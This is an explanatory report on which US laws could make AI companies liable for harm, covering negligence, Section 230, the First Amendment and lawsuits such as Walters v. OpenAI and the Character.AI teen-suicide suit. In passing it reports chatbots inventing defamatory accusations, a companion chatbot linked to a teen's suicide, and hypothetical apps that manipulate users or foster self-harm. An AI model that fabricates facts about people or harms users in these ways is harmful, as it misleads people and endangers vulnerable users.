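# Which US laws could hold AI developers liable for harm to privacy, fairness and well-being

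## What must someone prove to make an AI company pay for harm?

What a person harmed by AI must prove varies widely depending on which law they sue under. Congress has passed no general statute on liability for AI harms, so the law that applies is mostly old. Someone libeled by a chatbot, or turned down for a job by a screening program because of race, sues under rules that judges and legislators wrote with newspapers, employers and factories in mind. Many states have added newer statutes on matters such as personal data and deepfakes (realistic synthetic images, video or voices of real people).

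### Claims and their elements

A claim is a legal ground for asking a court for a remedy. The plaintiff (the person suing) must prove every element of a claim, meaning each fact the law requires, or the claim fails. Most claims against AI companies are torts, which are wrongful acts or omissions that injure someone. The most common tort is negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a primer for members of Congress, lists four elements of negligence: the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty, the defendant breached that duty, the plaintiff suffered an injury of a kind that courts recognize, and the breach caused the injury. To prove causation, the plaintiff must show that the injury would not have happened without the breach and that the link between them is direct enough, which usually means that the defendant could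 have foreseen the harm. Lawyers call this second requirement proximate cause.

Defendants challenge whichever element looks weakest. A woman sued OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in a Florida federal court, alleging that the chatbot encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. If a judge accepts that reply, the suit fails even if everything she alleges about ChatGPT is true.

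Other torts require different proof. In strict product liability, the plaintiff must show that a commercial seller sold a defective product and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the seller was careless. But a plaintiff who sues over a chatbot must first persuade the court that a chatbot is a product. For intentional torts, the plaintiff must show something about the defendant's purpose, and few companies set out to hurt their customers. The standard of proof is the same for all these torts. The U.S. Courts guide to civil cases gives it as "more likely than not", far below the criminal standard of proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

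### Whose law, and who may sue

Tort law is largely state law and largely common law, the rules that judges have built up case by case. Judges can therefore extend a common-law rule to chatbots without waiting for a legislature, but they do so one dispute at a time, and a Georgia court's ruling does not bind a Florida court. Statutes, the laws that legislatures pass, can change who may sue and what they must prove. Some set a fixed sum for each violation, so the plaintiff need not prove how much the harm cost. Some let injured individuals sue, which is called a private right of action, while others leave enforcement to the government. Congress can also displace state law, wholly or in part, by passing a federal statute, which is called preemption.

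A federal court can hear a state-law claim when the two sides come from different states and more than $75,000 is at stake, so an ordinary injury suit against a California company may well end up in federal court.

Both private individuals and state attorneys general sue AI companies. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports 13 complaints against the company on October 13 and 14, 2026. Private individuals brought four of them in a San Francisco state court. In a fifth, a proposed class action, a mother and her two children sued over OpenAI's acquisition of children's data and asked to represent many others with the same grievance. The other eight came from attorneys general, the chief legal officers of their states, including those of Arizona and West Virginia. An attorney general sues in the state's name and need not be a victim, whereas a private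 plaintiff must show a personal injury and a connection to the wrong (standing). The eight attorneys general shared lawyers, and large parts of their complaints are identical, but they filed separately. Florida had already sued in June, so nine state courts may now reach different conclusions about much the same allegations.

### From complaint to judgment

A lawsuit starts with a complaint, in which the plaintiff sets out the facts and the remedy sought. The defendant can answer it or first file a motion to dismiss, which California's state courts call a demurrer, usually arguing that the complaint states no valid claim even if everything in it is true. If the judge disagrees, the case moves to discovery, in which the two sides exchange documents and question witnesses under oath. This may be the plaintiff's first chance to see what the company knew about its own system. Either side can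 then ask for summary judgment, a decision without trial, by arguing that no factual dispute needs a trial and the law clearly favors its side. Very few cases reach a jury.

*Walters v. OpenAI* shows that a plaintiff can survive a motion to dismiss and still lose. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued in Georgia after ChatGPT, summarizing a real lawsuit for a journalist, invented an accusation that he had committed fraud and embezzlement. In January 2024 the judge refused to dismiss the case in a one-page order that came "without much explanation" (Law360, *OpenAI Must Face Defamation Suit From Ga. Radio Host*, 2024). Sixteen months later the same court granted OpenAI summary judgment, and Walters got nothing (Covington, *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI*, 2025). When a headline announces that a company "must face" a lawsuit, the plaintiff has met only the easiest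 requirement and has not yet proved any facts.

A plaintiff who wins can ask for money or a court order. Compensatory damages make up for the plaintiff's losses, including those that are hard to price, such as pain and mental anguish. In exceptional cases, courts can add punitive damages to punish especially bad conduct, though constitutional and statutory limits can cap them. An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it, and it may matter more than money to someone who wants a company to change its chatbot.

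Many cases end in a settlement instead, often on confidential terms. The best-known chatbot suit, which Megan Garcia filed in October 2024, ended this way. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide after using Character.AI, a service that lets people talk with invented characters. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to finalize the deal or reopen the suit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). A settlement sets no precedent, and the questions that Garcia's jury would have decided remain open. The judge's earlier rulings can still persuade other judges, but because they came from a trial court, they bind no other court.

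A plaintiff who wins must still collect the money. In October, Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Character.AI was bankrupt. Someone who wins a judgment against a bankrupt company generally has to seek payment alongside its other creditors, which is one practical reason to sue a richer defendant as well.

### Developer, deployer and user

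Garcia had sued several defendants. Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the settlement covered Character.AI, its two founders and Google. Choosing whom to sue is often the hardest decision in an AI case, because there can be up to three parties between the model and the harm.

The developer is the company that builds or trains the system. The deployer is the company or agency that puts it to use on people, such as an employer that screens applicants with software it bought. One company can be both, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. The user is the person who interacts with the system. A user can be the victim, as Setzer was, or the wrongdoer, as when someone makes a sexual deepfake of a classmate. In *Walters* the user was a journalist who got a false answer about a third person, so he was neither victim nor wrongdoer.

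Companies use this ambiguity. OpenAI argued in *Walters* that ChatGPT was only "a private drafting tool" and pointed to its terms of use, which make users "responsible" for what the system produces. Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI* (2024) treats the refusal to dismiss as a preliminary rejection of that argument, but the order is so brief that it is hard to know what the judge thought of it. The older doctrine that makes employers liable for their employees' torts also gives plaintiffs little help, since a chatbot is not an employee. Plaintiffs normally have to point to something the company itself did, such as releasing a system it had not tested properly.

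### A 2024 forecast: five harms, seven bodies of law

The broadest attempt to work out which of these laws might succeed against an AI company came from a lawyer and two computer scientists at the University of Washington. Cheong, Caliskan and Kohno (2024), in *Safeguarding human values*, borrowed their method from computer security, where researchers imagine attacks on a system before anyone carries them out. They gathered ten experts in security, machine learning, language processing and law, two of the three authors among them, and asked what people might use AI for, whom it would affect, what data it would need and what good or bad might follow. From the answers they wrote five stories set in the near future:

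1. A couple of rich school districts in Washington State can afford FancyEdu, an AI tutor, and by 2030 the gap between their students and everyone else's, in college admissions and later income, has widened more than threefold. Students from poorer districts sue the state for discrimination.
2. SecretEdu, a free learning app that nearly every student in a town uses, breeds hostility toward LGBTQIA+ people, and some students attack people at a parade. Advocacy groups sue the company, alleging that it meant to sway its users.
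3. Argumenta, a writing and translation tool, lets each online community adjust it by training it further on the community's own posts, and some versions turn out abuse aimed at particular people. Those people, who also see their private information spread online, want to sue the company.
4. MemoryMate builds a replica of Riley's former partner, Alex, with Alex's voice and mannerisms, and Riley withdraws from real relationships. The company refuses the family's plea to close the account, and Riley lands in the hospital after self-harm.
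5. MemoryMate+ adds explicit sex with the replica, and Riley becomes addicted to it. Alex, who never consented, learns of this from Riley's family and sets out to stop the company from copying people without permission.

The authors then did what a lawyer does with a new client. They identified the parties, looked up the statutes and cases, and asked which claims would work. Three outside specialists, in internet regulation, privacy and corporate law, each commented once between March and September 2023. The authors also assumed that AI companies could not use Section 230, the 1996 federal statute that bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of content someone else provided. They thought that was probably the right reading of the statute, but the assumption tilts the exercise toward plaintiffs, and the results are bleak for plaintiffs even so. This is how Cheong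 and colleagues rated the chance that each body of law could hold the AI company accountable, from the most promising law to the least:

| Body of law | 1. Unequal AI tutor | 2. Hostile learning app | 3. Community-tuned tool | 4. Replica and self-harm | 5. Sexual replica |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy laws | Unlikely | Unlikely | Maybe | Maybe | Maybe |
| Product liability | Unlikely | Maybe | Unlikely | Maybe | Unlikely |
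| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Maybe | Maybe |
| Defamation | Unlikely | Unlikely | Maybe | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Deepfake laws | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Maybe |
| Civil rights laws | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| US Constitution | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |

Of the 35 cells, 26 are "unlikely" and 9 are "maybe". None is "likely".

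A company's bad intent does little to help plaintiffs in these stories. SecretEdu's maker is one of only two companies among the five that act with bad intent, yet its column has a single "maybe", because it harmed a group through the acts of other people. The two replica stories, where one identifiable person suffers, have three each. Product liability gets a "maybe" only in the two stories that involve physical danger. The most promising laws, according to the paper, are narrow statutes such as Illinois's law on biometric data and California's on deepfakes, because these specify what companies must not do and spare victims much of the work of proving harm and causation. But the rights that Alex has in Illinois or California may be weaker or missing in another state, so some of the "maybes" depend as much on where the victim lives as on how a judge would rule.

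The table is only a rough guide to when an AI company would be liable. In the first story the students sue Washington State, not the maker of FancyEdu, so that column is barely relevant to an AI company's liability. Without it, the table has 19 "unlikely" ratings and 9 "maybe" ratings. The ratings are also coarse, since the article's text calls Alex's claim for emotional distress "likely to be effective" but the table rates it "maybe". The table has no row for ordinary negligence or consumer-protection law, although the main charge in the eight attorneys general's suits is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety. The stories were chosen partly to be intriguing, so the share of "unlikely" ratings is not an estimate of how often real plaintiffs would lose.

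Cheong, Caliskan and Kohno reported on the project page for the first draft of *Is the U.S. Legal System Ready for AI's Challenges to Human Values?* (2023) that two of the draft's 178 citations referred to publications that did not exist. They said they had removed both within days. Nothing suggests that the paper's ratings relied on those two citations.

The larger limitation is that Cheong and colleagues published the article on May 7, 2024, five months before Garcia filed her suit and a year before the summary judgment in *Walters*. Courts had said almost nothing by then about chatbots that harm people, so the 35 ratings are predictions that can be tested against the rulings since then.

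## Does Section 230 protect companies from suits over what their AI writes?

Section 230 probably protects a company when its AI only repeats what someone else wrote, but not when the AI invents the harmful statement. Most chatbot answers fall between those two cases, and courts have decided very little about them. Cheong and colleagues assumed that AI companies could not use the statute. The few trial judges who have looked at AI-written text since then have leaned the same way, though their rulings don't bind other courts. The question matters because a company with a valid Section 230 defense wins even if the plaintiff could prove every element of the claim.

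### The text, the test and the exceptions

Congress passed Section 230 in 1996 because earlier cases had made online services that deleted some offensive posts liable for the posts they missed, so it was safer to delete nothing. *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) describes this history. The decision comes from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, which therefore hears many suits against technology companies.

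One sentence in Section 230, titled *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, forbids courts to treat an online service as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider." An information content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. The words "in part" weaken AI companies' claim to this protection. A website and its user can both be providers of the same post, and the website then has no protection for it.

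Part of the Appeal's *What's the future of the Communications Decency Act in the 9th Circuit?* sets out the three-part test courts use to apply Section 230(c)(1). The defendant must provide or use an interactive computer service, the plaintiff must be trying to treat it as a publisher or speaker, and the information must come from someone other than the defendant.

A chatbot company should have little trouble showing that it runs an "interactive computer service", since the definition covers any provider that gives multiple users access to a server, including makers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content." The most likely exception is a model that runs entirely on the user's own device. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, think its maker could bring it under the definition by having the model contact a server for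 something as trivial as the time.

Whether a claim treats the company as a publisher depends on the duty the company allegedly broke. If the company could meet that duty only by monitoring other people's content, Section 230 bars the claim, whatever the plaintiff calls it. A negligence suit over a post the company didn't take down usually fails for this reason.

The statute also lists laws that it leaves alone:

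- federal criminal law
- intellectual property law
- the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, which restricts the interception of messages, and similar state laws
- since 2018, certain civil suits and state prosecutions over sex trafficking

Section 230 preempts state laws only if they are inconsistent with it. Cheong and colleagues mistakenly describe the exceptions to Section 230 as areas that it covers.

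In the Ninth Circuit, Section 230's intellectual property exception covers only federal rights such as patents, copyrights and trademarks. Someone whose face appears in a fake advertisement usually relies on the right of publicity, a state-law right to control the commercial use of one's name and likeness, so the exception does not help them in that circuit. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, has read the exception more broadly.

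### Material contribution

The hard question for AI is whether information comes from "another" provider, and the leading case on it involved Roommates.com, a site that matched people who had a room with people who wanted one. The site required subscribers to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and asked what they wanted in a roommate. Housing groups sued, alleging discrimination. In 2008 the full Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not protect the site's questions, or the profiles and searches it built from the answers, because the site had helped create the alleged illegality. Section 230 did protect the site from liability for bigoted comments that some subscribers wrote in an open comment box, because the site had supplied only the blank space.

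Courts now ask whether a service contributed materially to what made the content unlawful. Ordinary editing, such as trimming a message for length, does not count. *Roommates.com* gives the example of an editor who deletes the word "not" from a message saying that someone did not steal a piece of art. That deletion creates the libel, so the editor is responsible for it.

Under this test, Section 230 can protect a company from a suit over one sentence in a chatbot reply but not over another. Protection depends mainly on who supplied the part that breaks the law, and much less on how many of the words the AI wrote.

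### Four kinds of chatbot output

AI output that quotes a source word for word has the best chance of protection. If a chatbot quotes a newspaper's false accusation, the libel came from the newspaper, which the victim can still sue. Henderson and colleagues compare such quotations to the snippets in search results, which courts have consistently protected. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a Google snippet showed a man's name next to a reference to child indecency because a legal document listed his unrelated case right after someone else's indecency case. The Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, ruled for Google.

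Quoting a source can still create legal risk. Henderson and colleagues describe a system that answered a question about what to do during a seizure by quoting the part of a medical page that listed what *not* to do. Every word came from the page, but the selection reversed its meaning. A court could well treat that selection like the deleted "not", though the company could cite *O'Kroley* in its defense.

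A faithful summary of one source is probably protected too, because a snippet is already a crude summary. The protection doesn't cover errors that the chatbot introduces. If an article reports that a man was charged with fraud and the chatbot writes that he was convicted, the false part came from the chatbot. ChatGPT made this kind of error when it invented an accusation against Mark Walters in a summary of a real lawsuit.

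Section 230 may or may not protect a company whose chatbot combines many sources into one answer. Many chatbots now search for documents and then write an answer from them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Suppose one article reports that a doctor left a hospital in March and another reports that drugs went missing there in March, and the chatbot writes that the doctor left over the missing drugs. Both articles are accurate, but the chatbot created the libel by linking them. Henderson and colleagues expect courts to need a complicated analysis of how much of such an answer came from third parties. They add that citations may hurt the company, since they make a statement that the AI made up look like a report from an authority.

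A company's claim to Section 230 protection is weakest when its AI invents a fact, because nobody else provided that information. Invented facts have also led to the best-known libel suits against AI companies.

The answer may differ for the developer and the deployer. Henderson and colleagues think that a site that merely hosts other companies' models, as Hugging Face does with its chat service, is likely to have Section 230 protection even where the model's creator does not. From the host's point of view, the text comes from someone else. A deployer that writes its own instructions for the model, or feeds it its own documents, would have a harder time arguing that.

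### The argument for wider protection

Some lawyers think that Section 230 covers much more AI text than this. Jess Miers, whom Henderson and colleagues cite, argued in 2023 that it should protect ChatGPT. On this view, a language model has no content of its own, because other people wrote its training text and the user wrote the prompt. Courts have also protected automated features that predict or rearrange words. In *Obado v. Magedson* (2014), a New Jersey federal court protected search snippets. It also protected suggested search terms, because they only reflected what other people had connected with the plaintiff's name. And if Congress included software that can "digest" content, the maker of that software should still be protected when it produces a summary.

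Every writer draws on other people's words, yet a reporter who builds a story from interviews and documents is still responsible for it. Chatbots also differ from suggested search terms, which convey information about other users, because a chatbot can produce a sentence that no one has ever written. The definition of who can use Section 230 includes the word "digest", but that does not settle whether the digest itself is someone else's information.

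Justice Neil Gorsuch made a similar point at the 2023 Supreme Court argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, in which the family of a student killed in the 2015 Paris attacks sued over YouTube's recommendations of Islamic State videos. He said that AI "generates poetry, it generates polemics today," and that this is "content that goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content" and is not protected. Opponents of immunity often quote this, but he was working through a lawyer's argument and went on to say "let's assume that's right." The Court decided the case without interpreting Section 230.

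Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, who wrote Section 230 as members of Congress, told *The Washington Post* in 2023 that it would not protect chatbots. Judges usually give little weight to what legislators say about a law decades later. The statute's wording is a better argument, because it treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating content as a provider of that content.

### Could safety tuning cost a company its protection?

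Henderson and colleagues warn that making a model safer may weaken its maker's Section 230 defense. After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers usually adjust it with human feedback. People write sample answers or rate the model's own, and the developer trains the model on the results. A company that hires and instructs those people starts to look like it is writing its own material. Ratings that ordinary users give without the company's direction might count as third-party content. But users can also teach a model to produce abusive speech, as happened when people manipulated Microsoft's Tay chatbot.

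If supervising a model closely made a company more likely to lose Section 230 protection, careful companies would be worse off than careless ones, which is the problem Congress tried to solve in 1996. This risk is probably smaller than it sounds. Training a model to avoid libel does not contribute to a libel it produces anyway, so under *Roommates.com* the training should not count against the company. Companies also have little protection to lose for facts the model invents. The risk is mostly with summaries and syntheses, where a judge who is unsure whose words they are might treat the company's close supervision as a reason to attribute them to the company.

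Filters that block finished answers seem legally safer for companies than tuning the model, because a separate part of Section 230 protects good-faith decisions to restrict access to material the provider considers objectionable, no matter who wrote it.

### The first rulings on AI-written text

On March 24, 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal trial court in San Francisco decided two cases about stock scams on Meta's Facebook and Instagram. In both cases, criminals ran advertisements that used the names and faces of financial experts, moved the people who responded into WhatsApp groups, and urged them to buy shares that soon collapsed.

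In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors who lost money on a Chinese education company alleged that Meta's advertising tools had helped make the ads. Two of the tools selected and recombined material the advertiser supplied. Another, Advantage+ Creative, used generative AI to write new text and alter images. The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog by law professors, reprints much of the ruling in *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026). The post describes an experiment in which a Reuters journalist asked Advantage+ Creative for an ad offering 10% weekly returns. The tool included that offer and added lines such as "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?"

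Meta argued that its tools were neutral and that the scammers had provided the offending content. Seeborg disagreed, writing that the AI would not have produced the text without the scammers' prompts, "but that language is still the creation of Meta." If other judges follow him, companies will struggle to argue that a chatbot's words belong to the user who prompted it.

The Northern District of California's *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) involved the same kind of fraud, but the plaintiffs were financial professionals whom the scammers had impersonated. They alleged that Meta's algorithms had amplified the ads, but not that Meta had helped to create them. Seeborg held that amplification was only a way of spreading what the scammers had made, and that Section 230 barred most of the claims. He gave the plaintiffs 21 days to file an amended complaint.

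The two cases differ in what the plaintiffs alleged, and neither ruling established what Meta's tools had done. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) notes that Seeborg had to accept the *Bouck* allegations as true and that his decision binds no other court. The Reuters experiment shows only what the tool could write, not what it wrote for these scammers.

Procedure favors plaintiffs. Section 230 is an affirmative defense, so the company has to prove that it applies. To survive a motion to dismiss, a plaintiff needs only to allege facts that suggest a real dispute about whether it applies. Such disputes will often arise over AI text, because a user who received a false answer cannot see which parts came from a source and which the model made up. The company has the records, and the plaintiff may get them only in discovery.

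The *Bouck* investors got past Section 230, but in June 2026 Seeborg dismissed their case under a 1998 federal statute that bars certain state-law class actions about false statements connected with buying securities. If Meta had helped write the ads, the suit was about Meta's own false statements, which had led people to buy shares, so the statute applied. In July another judge in the same court dismissed two similar suits for the same reason. In *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, Goldman calls it the "Ninth Circuit switcheroo" when the facts that defeat the Section 230 defense also defeat the claim. That is a fair description of *Bouck*, but the securities statute would not bar a suit over a libel or a death.

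Deciding whose posts to carry is a publisher's job, so Section 230 can still protect that decision when AI is involved. In *Ryan v. X Corp.*, another case from the same court, a user sued over a suspended account and alleged that an AI system had selected it for suspension. Morrison Foerster (2025) reports that the court found X immune anyway.

The chatbot cases have mostly left this question unresolved. Character.AI did not raise Section 230 in its motion to dismiss Megan Garcia's suit, and OpenAI won *Walters* on ordinary defamation law. In July 2026 a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck proceed with a defamation suit over statements by Google's Bard chatbot. Claims Journal (2026) reports that she relied on ordinary defamation precedents at that stage. Companies may be reluctant to invoke Section 230 because they would have to argue that their chatbot's words are someone else's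 information, which is awkward when an accusation appears nowhere else.

### Suing over the design

Plaintiffs can also avoid Section 230 by suing over how a service works. The model is *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), in which the parents of two young men killed in a high-speed car crash alleged that a Snapchat filter encouraged reckless driving by displaying a user's speed on a photo or video. The Ninth Circuit let the suit proceed because the parents were suing Snap as the designer of a product, and Snap could have removed the filter without policing anything its users said.

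The same reasoning supports the many suits that accuse social media companies of building addictive products. In April 2026 Massachusetts's highest court let the state proceed with such a suit against Meta over features designed to keep teenagers on Instagram and Meta's own statements about safety. The law firm Quinn Emanuel sees the recent rulings as reflecting a change in how plaintiffs frame their claims, not a wholesale retreat from Section 230.

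The framing does not always work. In *Doe v. Grindr* (2025), a boy sued the dating app after men he met on it assaulted him. The Ninth Circuit rejected his claims because the features he blamed were neutral tools for other people's communications. The federal judge overseeing thousands of the addiction suits has ruled feature by feature, letting some claims proceed and blocking others that target Meta's role as a publisher.

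Some judges also want to reconsider whether Section 230 should protect recommendations. In 2026 a Ninth Circuit panel held in *Doe v. Meta* that Section 230 barred a suit blaming Facebook's algorithms for violence against the Rohingya minority in Myanmar, but all three judges joined opinions urging the full court to reconsider its precedents. *Section 230 is starting to show its cracks* (Forster, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reports that Judge Marsha Berzon would have limited the protection to traditional publishing decisions, which would exclude recommendations. The Third Circuit had already ruled against TikTok in 2024, treating its recommendations as the company's own speech, in a case about a ten-year-old who died attempting a choking challenge that the app had shown her.

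In chatbot cases, a plaintiff who can argue that the company wrote the harmful words does not need a design claim to get past Section 230. The design claim becomes important if a court decides that some AI output is third-party content.

### No immediate appeal

In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit made a Section 230 defense less useful, without changing what the statute covers. Meta had asked it to review the rulings that let parts of the addiction suits go forward. Normally a party must wait for a final judgment to appeal, with a narrow exception for rulings that a later appeal could not put right. Meta argued that the exception applied because Section 230 protects companies from being sued at all, and an appeal after trial could not restore that protection.

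Judge Jacqueline Nguyen, writing for the panel in *California v. Meta*, held that Section 230 gives "a defense to liability, not immunity from suit." An appeals court can still enforce such a defense after trial by reversing the judgment. Meta relied on the statute's words "No cause of action may be brought," but the panel read them as part of a provision that displaces inconsistent state laws. It also pointed out that Congress grants immunity from suit in plain terms when it means to. One antitrust statute, for example, expressly spares people the burden of discovery and trial. The Tenth Circuit had reached the same conclusion about Section 230 in 2016. According to The Next Web's *The Ninth Circuit let 2,400 addiction lawsuits proceed without touching Section 230* (2026), the court also refused to pause the first trial.

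The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for civil liberties online, called the result absurd. Its best point is that the full Ninth Circuit said in *Roommates.com* that Section 230 must protect websites from "having to fight costly and protracted legal battles," and a three-judge panel cannot overrule that. EFF worries less about Meta, which can afford lawyers, than about small forums that will delete lawful posts to avoid a suit.

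Mike Masnick makes a similar case in Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026). He cites the legal historian Jeff Kosseff, who says that Congress added the "no cause of action" sentence deliberately, to stop litigation. He also notes that Roommates.com lost part of its Section 230 defense in 2008 and spent four more years in court before winning. *Bouck* followed a similar course, but faster. Masnick concedes that no earlier Ninth Circuit decision had squarely settled whether a company could appeal at once, which is why the panel felt free to treat the older language as loose wording.

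In *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can't Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which had filed a brief supporting the plaintiffs, welcomed the decision. It thinks the companies want early appeals mainly to avoid discovery.

Both sides are right about the stakes, since an early appeal can spare a company years of defending a suit the plaintiff will lose, but can also delay a deserving plaintiff's access to evidence for years. The ruling will matter a great deal for AI, because several of the largest developers are in California and Section 230 disputes about AI text are likely to depend on facts. A developer that loses its motion there can ask the trial judge for permission to appeal early, but the judge can refuse, as one did when Meta asked in one group of the cases.

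The Supreme Court could change this. EPIC reported on August 24 that Meta had asked the justices to hear the case, and that the Court had turned down every recent Section 230 petition. Meta's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), from a Nevada case, asks the Court to interpret the "publisher or speaker" sentence.

### Bills in Congress

Congress could also settle the matter. In June 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would have made clear that the statute does not apply to generative AI. It expired without becoming law. Henderson and colleagues pointed out that the bill could also help AI companies, since they can argue that Congress would not need to exclude AI if the statute already did. In December 2025 Senators Lindsey Graham and Dick Durbin proposed repealing all of Section 230 two years after their bill's enactment.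 Repeal would expose ordinary websites to suits over their users' posts, but it would change much less for an AI company whose chatbot makes things up.

If a company loses Section 230 protection because its AI's words count as its own, the First Amendment may protect those words as the company's expression. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* makes this argument about social media platforms, but the law firm is not sure that courts will accept it. On August 5, 2026, a federal judge refused to block California's restrictions on addictive feeds for minors, which Meta and others had challenged.

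## Does the Constitution help the person harmed or the AI company?

The Constitution mostly helps the AI company. Constitutional rights limit what government may do, so a person harmed by a private company's chatbot usually cannot sue under them. But when someone sues over what the chatbot wrote, the company can argue that the First Amendment protects it as free speech. People have won constitutional cases over algorithms, but mainly against government agencies.

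### State action

The Fourteenth Amendment requires states to use fair procedures before taking someone's life, liberty or property (due process), and not to treat people differently without an adequate reason (equal protection). The Fifth Amendment puts similar limits on the federal government. The Fourteenth Amendment's guarantees have applied only to state action, meaning conduct attributable to government, since 1883, when the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on discrimination in inns and theaters. Victims usually sue under Section 1983, a Reconstruction-era statute that allows suits against anyone who violates federal rights while using power granted by state law.

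This requirement defeats one of the five hypothetical lawsuits in the 2024 study. Cheong and colleagues concluded that people attacked by users of SecretEdu, the learning app that breeds hostility toward LGBTQIA+ people, have no equal protection claim against its maker, because a private company built the app without government funding or endorsement. Government funding alone would probably not have changed the result. In *Rendell-Baker v. Kohn* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a private school's decisions to fire staff were private, even though nearly all the school's money came from public sources.

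A private company can count as the state in a few circumstances. The Court summarized the main ones in *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019):

- The company performs a function that governments have traditionally and exclusively performed.
- The government compels the company to take the action at issue.
- The government acts jointly with the company.

Few functions are exclusive enough to government to make a private company that performs them a state actor. Running elections qualifies, but the Court held in *Halleck* that operating public-access television channels for New York City does not. It has also held that supplying electricity does not, even when the state heavily regulates the utility. The plaintiff also has to connect the government to the specific act that caused the harm, so government contracts alone aren't enough.

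The most useful precedent for someone suing a contractor is *West v. Atkins* (1988). A private doctor treated prisoners part-time under a contract with North Carolina, and the Supreme Court held that he acted for the state because the state had a constitutional duty to provide that care and had delegated it to him. A developer that only licenses software to an agency seems much less like the prison doctor, since officials still make the decisions. The comparison is stronger if the developer runs the system and the system's output determines who loses a benefit, but courts have said little about how *West* applies to AI.

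### The unequal AI tutor

The study's first story involves state action because students from poorer districts sue Washington State over FancyEdu, the AI tutor that only rich districts can afford. Their obstacle is *San Antonio Independent School District v. Rodriguez*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1973 (the study gives 1974). Texas paid for schools partly through local property taxes, so districts with valuable property could raise far more. Cheong and colleagues reproduce 1968 figures showing taxable property worth $5,875 per student in the inner-city districts and $29,650 in the suburban ones. Just over half of inner-city teachers worked on emergency permits, against 5% in the suburbs. State aid did not narrow the gap because it was almost the same per student in both.

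Courts usually ask only whether the government had a rational reason for treating people unequally. They examine a policy much more closely if it burdens a fundamental right, such as voting, or sorts people by a suspect classification, such as race. In *Rodriguez*, the Court held by five votes to four that education, however important, is not a fundamental right under the federal Constitution. It also declined to treat the families as a suspect class based on wealth, partly because no child had been completely deprived of schooling. Texas therefore needed only a rational reason, and preserving local control of schools was enough.

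FancyEdu's challengers would probably lose for the same reasons. They still have schools and teachers, and Washington could defend the difference as the result of letting districts choose their own software. Cheong and colleagues see a trend in lower courts toward recognizing a right to basic education, but doubt that such a right would cover a specialized tutor. The trend is also weaker than their account suggests. In 2020 a panel of the Sixth Circuit recognized a right to a basic minimum education in a case brought by Detroit students, but the full court vacated the decision weeks later and the case settled.

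The students have a better argument under Washington's own constitution, which makes education the state's "paramount duty". In *McCleary v. State* (2012), the state's Supreme Court ruled that the legislature was underfunding schools, and it later fined the state $100,000 a day for failing to comply. But *McCleary* was about basic education, so the students would have to persuade a court that an AI tutor had become part of it. That is easier to imagine in 2030 than when the study came out. If the students won, the state might well buy more copies of FancyEdu, which would benefit the company that sells it.

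### Suits against agencies that use algorithms

Constitutional claims have worked best where a government agency used an algorithm to take something away from people. State action is obvious in these cases, and the usual claim is a denial of procedural due process. Before the government ends a benefit or a contract job that a person has a legal right to, it must explain why and give the person a fair chance to object. This is hard if officials cannot explain the software.

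The Houston school district rated teachers partly by comparing their students' test results with a statistical prediction. SAS, a software company, calculated the ratings with a secret formula, and the district used low ratings as a reason to end teachers' employment. The teachers and their union sued, and in May 2017 a federal magistrate judge allowed their procedural due process claim to go to trial because the teachers had no way to check whether their scores were right. The district also would not promptly correct an error in one teacher's score, since that could change everybody else's.

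The judge rejected the teachers' other constitutional claims, including equal protection, because even a crude measure of teaching can be rational. The district settled that October and agreed not to fire teachers over such scores as long as the scores could not be verified. The teachers won this protection without anyone proving that the formula was inaccurate.

In Idaho, the court did examine the quality of the formula. The state's Medicaid program used it to set care budgets for about 4,000 adults with developmental disabilities. When some budgets fell sharply, officials at first called the formula a trade secret, but the American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho sued and obtained it. The state had built the formula from a small set of past records after discarding about two-thirds of them as incomplete or unreliable. In 2016 a federal judge ruled that the budgets were arbitrary enough to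 violate due process and that the state's appeals process did not reliably correct them. The state then settled and agreed to develop a new system.

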